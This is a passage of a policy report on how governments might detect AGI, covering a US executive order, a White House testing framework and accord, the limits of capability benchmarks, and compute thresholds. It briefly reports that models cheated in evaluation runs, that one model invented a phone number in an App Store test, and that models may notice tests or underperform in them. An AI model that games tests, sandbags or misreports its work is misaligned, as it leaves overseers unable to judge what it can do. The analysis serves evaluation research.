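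Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, so Congress could still create a licensing system, and agencies keep their powers under other laws. Another section follows the use-based approach by telling the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

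The order's main weakness as a way to detect AGI is that it measures only cyber ability. A model needs to write software, plan and recover from mistakes to carry out a long attack, so a sudden improvement in cyber ability might be a sign of broader progress. But a model could become an excellent hacker while remaining poor at teaching, managing a project or learning a new job. With 30 days of access, officials could test these abilities too, but the order does not require it.

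Developers can't train a model on the questions in a secret benchmark, and the NSA can change the benchmark without waiting for Congress. But outsiders couldn't tell if it had become too easy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors because they do not depend on developers for money.

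Under the voluntary order, a company can avoid an unwelcome result by not asking for a test, and a company that never plans to release a model has no release date to trigger the process. If Congress required every developer to take the same cyber test, companies could no longer decline and officials would see more models, but they would still learn little about the models' general ability. People might even take a low score as official confirmation that a model was nowhere near AGI.

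### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not disclose the document, the test metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed the framework with officials at the White House the next day.

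Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that were almost ready for launch instead of early checkpoints. Testing at that stage would make the results more relevant to the version customers receive, but it would give little warning of a new ability and come too late to prevent anyone from building the model.

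During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment and the company would limit its own employees' access, a condition that goes further than most earlier proposals. If this is accurate, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month. The review would also harm America's lead more, since researchers might have to work without their company's best model. But the condition would not affect models that companies never submit.

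The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This may help smaller developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers prefer models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion would also cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the White House also largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

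On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. They included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the free-market R Street Institute, as well as the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories accept that the government may need to keep some parts confidential.

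The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that were still unknown, including which models it covers and who has seen it. He also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal for early warning, because Britain's AI Security Institute produced some of the best public evidence about Mythos. The White House does not appear to have released the framework by early December.

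Conner calls the arrangement licensing in practice. His evidence begins with the June export controls on Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department imposed them ten days after Trump signed the order, and they forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

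Others reached the same conclusion from different political positions. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described GPT-5.6 as waiting for government approval. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, called the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray had already warned in June, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), that the voluntary system "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

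The description fits the launch of GPT-5.6 fairly well, because OpenAI delayed the model's general release at the government's request and waited about 12 days for permission. It is less clear whether the description fits the system as a whole. The main evidence comes from two companies over about four weeks, and nobody outside the government knows how it would treat a company that politely refused. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government intervened only at release, so the same approach could keep AGI off the market but would not prevent a company from building it or using it internally.

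### The White House Accord

Trump then moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains, the companies made four commitments:

- They will monitor their models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
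- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of each company's board will oversee the process and receive the reports.

Because monitoring starts during training, the Accord may be more useful for early warning than the executive order. A company might notice months before release that a model had become much more capable. But the auditors report to the company's directors, and the Accord gives neither officials nor the public a right to see the results. It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so different companies' findings may be hard to compare.

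Critics of legislation can point out that the Accord is moving quickly. The signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. They also said they would "aim" for their board committees to meet by the end of January.

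The Accord binds only the companies that signed it, and only morally, as Trump put it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. The Accord leaves open turning its commitments into law "over time".

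On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. If they define it as broadly as the order uses the term, an ordinary chatbot will count as superintelligence. Congress would then need another term for AI far more capable than people, and any law that imposed special duties based on the federal definition would cover far more systems than its supporters intended.

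Existing law might provide some enforcement, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised an independent audit and never arranged one could face an investigation. But the Accord does not say how thorough an audit must be, so a company could probably keep its promise with a superficial audit.

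## Can current tests measure a model close to human ability?

The auditors hired under the White House Accord, the NSA officials who design the classified cyber benchmark and the companies that write California's release reports all need to measure what a model can do. Tests gave useful warning of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, but today's tests are weakest when a model is about as good as a skilled person at many kinds of work, which is the level that matters for detecting AGI.

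### How evaluators build a test

To compare a model with humans, evaluators need tasks, a way to score them, human results, and a set-up in which the model can do its best. METR's time-horizon measurements are a well-documented example. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this figure.

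METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are written so that someone with no background in a project can start immediately and a program can check the result. To measure each task's difficulty, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to complete it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finished a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, it would count as a 6-hour task.

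These human times are less precise than they look. METR leaves out failed attempts, so a task that defeated several people can look shorter than it is. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert, because its testers lack the background of someone who does similar work every day. It suggests thinking of a 2-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the measure rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers. If every time were wrong by the same factor, the trend over the years would still hold, but the comparison with people, which a test for AGI needs, would be wrong by that factor.

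The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It also fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. Then it runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had a large enough budget to finish. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

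METR then fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which it reaches 50%. Individual tasks of that length can still have much higher or lower success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Success on such a test is usually stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a realistic 32-step attack can carry out attacks of that kind, but failure shows only that it did not succeed with the tools, instructions and budget it was given. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists incidental obstacles that can stop a capable model, including a CAPTCHA, a limit on how often it may use a website, or a badly made button. Somebody else may remove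 the obstacle a month later, allowing the same model to succeed.

Successes can mislead too, because a model may have seen the answer in training or found a loophole in the scoring. Evaluators can check for both by reading the records of a run and testing the model on new questions. When a model fails, they have no comparable way to show that nobody will find a set-up in which it succeeds.

### One model, two scores

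GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with ARC Prize's plain interface and 99.9% with OpenAI's context-management features, which control how much of a long history stays available to a model as it works. The model was the same in both cases, so the gap shows how much the set-up can affect a score. An official who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that Astra was still well short of people on these puzzles.

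Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the plain interface to compare models because it puts every developer under the same conditions. The higher score is more useful for early warning, since customers and attackers can also add supporting software.

ShellBench, a newer benchmark of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, showed a similar effect across several models. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the first and 38.1% in the second. The model generally mattered more than the environment, but the environment had a larger effect on stronger models. If this holds more widely, the uncertainty from elicitation will be largest for the models closest to AGI.

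Getting a model to perform at its best is also expensive. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents wrote a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), at a cost that Kapoor and colleagues put at about $20,000. A benchmark with 200 tasks of that size, each run six times, would cost $24 million for a single model. Evaluators therefore run benchmarks on much smaller budgets. This is fine for comparing average performance, but it can miss what a determined, well-funded user could get from the model.

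Outside evaluators also depend on developers for information. METR tested GPT-5 before its release, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Asking was sensible, but even this independent test relied partly on the word of the company that wanted to release the model.

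None of the state laws specifies how a test must be set up. A developer could truthfully publish a score equivalent to Astra's 62.7% and leave readers with too low an estimate of the model's ability. A rule requiring developers to report the best score anyone at the company had obtained, along with the budget and supporting software used, would give officials much more information.

### The ceiling on time horizons

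METR can measure a model's time horizon only if some of METR's tasks are too hard for the model, and few were too hard for Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for that model, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

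Five tasks are very few, and running each one six times adds less information than it seems to, because a model that passes a task once often passes it every time. Suppose, for simplicity, that each task is one all-or-nothing trial and that a model's true success rate on tasks of this length is 50%. About 38% of the time, it would pass either at least four of the five tasks or at most one. Evaluators could then easily mistake it for a much stronger or weaker model.

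In January 2026, METR introduced a larger suite of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the earlier results did not depend too heavily on the choice of tasks. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated". In April, the newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

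Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR lacked hard enough tasks only because it used a 50% success threshold. He argued that plenty of tasks would still be too hard for Mythos at 80%, and more at 95%. He is right about the 80% threshold, at which Mythos had a horizon of about 4 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. But METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and would be sensitive to mistakes in the tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect model scores 99%.

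How much reliability matters depends on the use. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again, but an employer would not replace an accountant with it. Marcus's objection is therefore stronger against claims that a model is close to AGI than against warnings about dangerous abilities.

In June, METR said it could not produce a robust estimate of the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, because the model had cheated in some runs and the result depended on how METR scored them. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If the length of task models can complete doubles every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, that range covers about a year and a half of progress.

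There may be no neutral way to score a run in which a model exploits a loophole. Such a run does not show whether the model has the skill the task was meant to measure, though finding the loophole may have taken some ability.

### Longer and harder tasks

METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence from public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

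The longer tasks should let the tests measure more capable models, but estimates of how long people take to complete them are less reliable than measured times. If three people each spent 160 hours on a task at $150 an hour, timing it would cost $72,000, and timing 50 such tasks would cost $3.6 million. The work would take at least a month, during which developers could release a better model.

Models still had plenty of room to improve on the open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress on tasks that a program can check has remained exponential in some areas, so models seem to be improving faster at work with clear answers than at work that needs judgment.

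That finding is useful for assessing AGI because so much professional work needs judgment. It also means a test can still separate models from people if experts mark it. But experts disagree with each other and take longer than a program. If the designs METR received are typical, evaluators cannot yet rely on AI to invent harder tests.

METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on passing or failing. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours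 of human work, or about $2,500.

Six models started from the contest's March 2026 record, which was already highly optimised, and could spend up to $10,000 on each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved on the record by about 1%, and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

A graded measure like this is much harder to exhaust, because a model that does well can always spend more trying to improve further. But METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and a single contest about training speed covers very little of what people do at work. Such a contest would be more informative about automated AI research than about AGI in general.

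### Benchmarks that run out

Mathematics benchmarks have reached their limits even faster. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it then solved the last problem no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

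The two scores are not quite comparable. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Flawed questions may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures, but they cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to almost 98%.

ARC-AGI-3 went from difficult to nearly solved in about six months. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored around half a percent. One of Astra's two scores is now close to the maximum, though its plain-interface score still leaves some room for improvement.

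Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. This is partly because models improve, but test questions also leak into training data. Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task specified precisely enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough to train on. Developers now train models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks that closely resemble benchmarks.

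When a model gets almost everything right on a test, evaluators may have to guess at the limits of its ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure how long a task Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 small benchmarks used, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on only 4. To get even a rough estimate, the researchers added ten made-up benchmarks with longer tasks. They are open about this, but their estimate depends partly on invented data.

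Even an unsaturated benchmark does not show how far a model is from human ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A rise from 90% to 95% might mean that a model learned a powerful new way to reason, or only that it stopped making a common mistake. If this is right, GPT-5's score of 57% on the ten-domain definition of AGI does not mean that it was 57% of the way to AGI, and the remaining 43 points might take one year or twenty.

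Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month, tests that a computer generates as it runs them, and secret question sets under strict access controls. They want governments and charities to fund this work independently of the companies that build the models. These measures would not let the tests measure higher levels of ability, because a model that has mastered problems of a given difficulty can solve new ones of the same difficulty just as easily.

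### Tests and real work

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. The gap exists partly because models' abilities are uneven. According to the report, leading systems answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. A test made up of science questions will therefore make a model look closer to human ability than a test of counting or error recovery.

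METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model could therefore match people on a two-day programming task but fail at a ten-minute task in another field.

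Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. His figures are uncertain because he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and inferred the benchmark estimates from a general index of ability instead of testing the models directly. Staff who know a project well also work faster than METR's testers, which might by itself explain up to a tenfold difference.

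OpenAI's numbers, without Naam's adjustments, suggest a smaller gap in the same direction. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Several months earlier, Mythos had completed about half of the METR tasks that would take a person 16 hours. The tasks and models were different, so dividing one figure by the other would not give a valid conversion rate.

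Epoch got a similar result by testing models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models attempted real Epoch tasks and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. This is one small research organisation's standard, but employers will judge models in much the same way.

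### Open-world evaluations

If benchmarks can make models look stronger or weaker than they are, it makes sense to watch a model attempt a real job. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. The model gets one long, messy task, usually with access to real websites or customers, and researchers study the record of what it did. They may help the model past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The group includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, and researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute.

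In their first experiment, researchers asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, sign it, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

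A benchmark that scored only the finished code would have missed much of this, including the phone number that the agent invented for Apple's reviewers. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because people may soon use agents to submit spam apps in large numbers. Testing one model thus gave a company a practical warning before the problem became common.

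The same features make open-world evaluations poor measures of ability. A single attempt does not show how often the agent would succeed. Researchers cannot rank models fairly when each run goes differently, and the more they help an agent, the harder it is to tell how much of the work it did itself. An agent may also find a solution on the internet that was not there a year earlier. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks.

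To support a claim that a model is AGI, evaluators would need to see it succeed in many occupations, as judged by people who know each one. A lawyer could assess its work on a legal case, and an engineer could assess its bridge design. The results would probably be better evidence than any current benchmark score, but each test might take weeks, and the process would be too slow to repeat for every new model and update.

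### The delay of human trials

Another approach is to test whether people can do more with a model than without it. This matters especially for biological weapons, where a high score on written questions does not show that a beginner could do the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks between June and August 2025, some with language models and some with only the internet.

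The researchers found no significant difference in how many people completed the whole series. About four people did so with language models (5.2%) and about five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect, so it is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Companies had released newer models by then, and the trial could not show how much those models would help a beginner. No comparable laboratory result for a 2026 model seems to have appeared by October. Developers have added safeguards without waiting for such trials. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added them in 2025, for much the same reason that Anthropic took its precaution with Claude Opus 4.

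A trial of AGI's effect on ordinary work would face the same delay. If researchers spent three months comparing office workers with and without a model and six months analysing the results, the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time they finished.

### What a pass is worth

Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model may also perform below its real ability in a test. These problems weaken a reassuring test result much more than a worrying one.

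Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose officials care about a threshold of ability, and before testing they think there is a 10% chance that a new model is over it. Their test detects 70% of the models that are over the threshold and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that are under it. Out of 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| Invented example | Over the threshold | Under the threshold | Total |
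|---|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Model passes | 30 | 810 | 840 |

Of the 840 models that pass, 30 are over the threshold, so a pass lowers the officials' estimate that a model is over it from 10% to about 3.6%. That is useful but far from proof of safety. An alarm raises the estimate to about 44%, because only 70 of the 160 alarms are correct, even though the test is right about most models.

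Suppose instead that the test detects only 40% of the models over the threshold, because of poor elicitation or because some models underperform. Sixty of them pass, along with the same 810 others, so the chance that a passing model is over the threshold rises to about 6.9%. If officials allowed release only when the risk was below 5%, the first test could justify release but this one could not. Officials might be unable to tell the two tests apart, because nobody knows the true detection rate for an ability that no earlier model has had.

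A second test helps only if it can catch what the first missed. If a model passed two independent tests that each detect the ability 70% of the time, the chance that it had the ability anyway would fall to about 1.2%. If both tests used the same weak set-up, passing the second would provide almost no further evidence.

The starting estimate matters even more as models improve. If officials start with a 50% chance that a model is over the threshold, a pass on the better test lowers that chance to 25%, and a pass on the weaker one lowers it only to 40%.

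## Can compute thresholds and forecasts show AGI coming before training?

Before training starts there is no model to test, and the most informative number in a developer's plans is usually the amount of computation. Officials can use a compute threshold to learn that a company is about to train a very large model. To know that the model will be AGI, they would also need a reliable way to predict a model's abilities from the computation used to train it.

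### What training compute predicts

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why lawmakers like compute as a measure. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and developers can estimate the amount before training starts. Outsiders can check it without learning how the model works. Compute also tracks cost, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

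There are two ways to estimate training compute. One multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. The other multiplies the model's active parameters by the number of word fragments in its training data, and then by six. For each parameter and fragment, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion fragments, so the second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

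Training compute is a good guide to how well a model will predict the next fragment of text, because errors fall smoothly as compute grows, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues find a weaker link between compute and average scores across many tasks, and they do not consider compute a reliable guide to performance on any single task. An official who knew that a planned training run would use more compute than earlier ones could expect a better model overall, but could not tell whether it could complete a software project that takes several weeks.

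Training compute has also become a weaker guide to a model's abilities. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the main laws were based on the assumption that abilities would come from ever larger pre-training runs, while companies were turning to models that "reason" by doing more computation when they answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model for training after the pre-training run. The laws count this later training but not the compute used when a customer runs the model, so two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in what they can do.

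### The thresholds in Europe, California and New York

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the 10^26 used in California and New York, and it is less rigid. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model carries no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below it to the systemic-risk category. In the two states, a model at or below 10^26 does not count as a frontier model, however capable it is.

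Only the EU's threshold triggers a notice about a particular model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know that it will one to three weeks before the run begins. A company that learned one week ahead and used its full two weeks would notify officials a week after training started. Since large runs usually last two to four months, officials would still hear of the model well before it was finished.

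They would not learn much about it, though. In the notice, the developer has to state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. The Commission asks for expected benchmark results only when a developer claims that its model will not be among the most advanced. A company that expected to build AGI and accepted the extra duties would not have to disclose that expectation in its notice.

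The rules for counting computation also leave gaps. If a company generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the computation for all 100. But the company can leave out research experiments that its staff used only to learn how to train more efficiently. It can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

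New York's legislature adopted a separate threshold for distilled models and later removed it. The original RAISE Act treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act dropped this clause, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

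Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 operations and then distils it into a smaller one using 10^25. At 5 × 10^14 useful operations per second and $2 per chip-hour, the smaller model would cost about $11 million. The original act would have covered this smaller model, but the final act does not. The company would still have duties because of the larger model, but it would not need a release report for the smaller one. If a different company distilled the model, using answers it had bought from the first, it might have no duties at all.

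Both states treat fine-tuning more strictly, adding the compute of later modifications to that of the original run. A company that adapts somebody else's frontier model may therefore become a frontier developer itself, and Cooley advises such companies to check whether they have. A developer could get similar abilities by two routes, but the original run's compute would count only if it used fine-tuning.

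### How long a threshold keeps covering an ability

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose an ability now takes C operations and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes C/g^t. A threshold of T covers models with that ability until C/g^t has fallen to T, which happens after

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g) years.

If the ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today, it starts at 5 times the American threshold and 50 times the European one.

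| Yearly fall in compute needed | Coverage at 10^26 | Coverage at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 18 months | 43 months |
| 6 times | 11 months | 26 months |
| 16 times | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60 times | 5 months | 11 months |

Estimates of g vary this much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. The low end comes from Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, who estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. The table's rate of 6 is slightly above that range.

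The rates of 16 and 60 come from an analysis that Aaron Scher published in December 2025. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, and he warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements made after pre-training, while Ho's team had mostly studied pre-training in earlier models. He also tracked the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Some of these models' developers may have learned from a leader's published methods or trained on its outputs, so his figures are probably better for predicting how soon others will catch up than how fast the leaders will improve.

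Even the slower rates are a problem for California. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, according to the text of S.B. 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, but the California State Assembly analysis lists that power among the provisions cut late in the process. Any change now depends on the legislature acting on the recommendations. At a rate of 6 or more, the margin in the example would run out before the next yearly review.

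*The Closing Window* also considers the extreme case of training a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. At 10^14 useful operations per second, one card performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in a year. By the same formula, an ability that takes 5 × 10^26 operations today would come within its reach in about 11 years at g = 3, or about 4 years at g = 16. Those dates are unreliable because they extend a trend across five orders of magnitude, and a small card may not have enough memory for the job. They still suggest that no fixed threshold could keep an ability out of reach permanently.

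The computer scientist Sara Hooker considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Her objection is strong against using a threshold to prevent AGI, because prevention requires stopping every developer. It is weaker against using a threshold as a warning, because officials mainly need to notice the first one.

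### Catching only the leading models

Supporters of thresholds can reply that the companies at the front do not use better methods to save compute. They use them to train still better models. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so the largest runs pulled further above any fixed line even as older abilities slipped below it. Erben and colleagues therefore advise against using thresholds to track a fixed level of ability. They would use them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, much as Heim and Koessler proposed a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). (Lennart Heim worked on both papers.)

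This creates the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold then catches too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, but by the end of 2028 even that would cover at least four times as many models as they want examined. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so.

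A moving threshold would suit this purpose better. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run and reviewing it twice a year. But companies rarely publish their training compute, so a regulator would need the power to demand the figures. Developers might also find it harder to predict whether the law would apply to their next model.

The most advanced model may not come from the largest training run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the considerably more capable GPT-5 that August, but Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI gained more from extra training after pre-training than from a larger pre-training run, and it applied that extra training to a smaller model because it was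 short of time.

A threshold that flagged only training runs using record amounts of compute would have caught GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. A threshold at a tenth of the record would have caught both, provided GPT-5 used at least a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5. The reply therefore holds as long as the threshold is well below the record. But officials comparing the two models' compute in advance would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable.

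Epoch considered GPT-5 an exception that OpenAI would probably not repeat, and the more than 100,000 chips used for GPT-6 Astra fit that view. But the exception came when developers had found a new way to improve their models. If AGI depends on another such discovery, compute may be least informative just before AGI arrives.

### Triggers based on the company

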